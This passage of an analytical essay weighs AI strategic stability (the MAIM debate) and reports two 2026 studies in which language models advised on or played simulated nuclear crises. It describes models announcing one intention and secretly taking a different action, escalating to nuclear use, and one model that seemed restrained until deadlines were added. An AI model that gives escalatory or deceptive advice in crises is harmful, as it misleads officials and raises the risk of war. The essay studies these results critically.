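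Ordinary security measures could also upset the balance. A company that protects its models from criminals also protects them from foreign governments. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the threat against them would depend on missiles alone, which it calls dangerously unstable. This resembles the security dilemma Jervis described, because a rival could see better data center security as preparation for a bid to dominate.

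Critics of MAIM would rather reduce the danger of falling behind than threaten the leader. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. RAND researchers recommend "AGI Rideout," in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare defenses against a rival's AI weapons. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay easy to cripple.

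MAIM's critics have the better argument if states can survive a period of inferiority. Jervis similarly thought that a state that could survive betrayal had less to fear from cooperating. But resilience might not be enough if superintelligence would give its first owner permanent control. Perry World House's contributors debate whether artificial general intelligence would alter the nuclear balance at all, or mainly give more actors destructive abilities. If it mainly spread those abilities, no single state would gain the lead that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

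Even a government that believed in such a lead might gain little from an attack. Destroying a data center might delay a rival by a year. A state three months behind could use that year to get ahead, but a state that lacked chips might still be nearly as far behind afterward, and it would have started a war with a nuclear power.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers use simulations to study how AI advice affects nuclear crises. Studies in 2024 found that language models tended to escalate in war games and sometimes chose more aggressive actions than human experts did. Two larger studies in 2026 used newer models.

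Payne, of King's College London, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and revealed the change only to the player whose action it was.

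| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Chose all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Never, but simulated accidents took it there twice |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

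GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost every game against another model, mostly because it held back while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won 75 percent of its games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. This result is the most relevant to the argument about speed because a test without time pressure would have made the model look safe. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

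The outcome also depended on which models played. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat in the same dispute. This fits Jervis's point that a dangerous situation need not produce a spiral if both sides are restrained, although the result is about programs rather than states.

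The design also encouraged aggression. The games rewarded victory and always produced a winner, whereas real crises often end in compromise. In some games, the instructions included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne reports that the models' reasoning referred to closing windows of opportunity in every game of this type, but this partly repeated the instructions.

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country that the model was advising. They put each of the resulting 9,514 questions to eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

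Nuclear use was rare here, with every model choosing it in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 percent of answers for ERNIE and 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Models chose these options far more often when advising North Korea (31 percent) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

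The answers were also inconsistent, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. A model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give it in all five runs only about 44 percent of the time, so the answers may be more stable than the 43 percent figure suggests. It is more worrying that models gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24 percent of the questions. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

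Part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about nuclear use comes from the length of the games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. The rest probably comes from how the models reacted to each other and from the pressure to win. A low rate of nuclear use in answers to single questions is therefore weak evidence that models would avoid it in a long crisis.

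Neither study shows what a government would do. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and their format left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. A real leader has advisers, domestic opponents and a family who would die in a nuclear war. Companies have also released newer models since these tests. To learn whether AI advice makes war more likely, researchers would need to compare how officials handle the same simulated crisis with and without it, and measure how often they follow bad advice. Such an experiment would still not reproduce the fear officials feel in a real crisis.

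### What Russia means by deterrence

An AI adviser's recommendations may also rest on wrong assumptions about a rival. Zatsepina argues that this danger is especially serious with Russia, because Russian and Western strategists mean different things by deterrence. In the West, the word usually means preventing an attack by threatening to respond. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" and includes acting early to shape what an opponent does. It covers conventional weapons, cyber operations and information campaigns as well as nuclear forces, in peace and in war. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also deliberately leaves opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of a response.

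Suppose Russia moves nuclear warheads out of storage to discourage NATO from sending troops to a neighboring country. Russian officers see this as a way to prevent a war. A Western warning system has learned to treat such movements as preparation for an attack, so it raises its estimate of the danger, and NATO disperses its aircraft. A Russian system might then classify the dispersal as preparation for a first strike. All of this could happen with both systems working as their designers intended.

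Zatsepina thinks AI makes such errors more likely because it is fast and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Officials may also treat its conclusions as more objective than a colleague's. She sees in Russia the same fear of inferiority that Kania found in the PLA, and an old Soviet ambition to "catch up and overtake" that is now applied to AI. In 2021, Defense Ministry researchers recommended that Russia use AI to analyze the situation when considering nuclear use, but leave the final decision to officials.

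This shows how a misreading could happen, but not that AI would make it more common. Zatsepina makes no claim about what Russia has built into its nuclear command. People already misread foreign doctrines without AI, and a well-designed program could offer several interpretations where a hurried analyst might think of one. A follow-up test by Jensen and colleagues gives slight support to this possibility, since a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

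But knowing a government's policy is easier than judging whether it will keep to that policy under pressure. Chinese signals are also hard to interpret. *Weishe* (威慑), the Chinese term for deterrence, also covers pressing an opponent to do something, so a missile test near Taiwan could be a warning against a declaration of independence or a demand for concessions. An American program that accounted for only one of these meanings could give a president a confident but mistaken assessment of what China wants.
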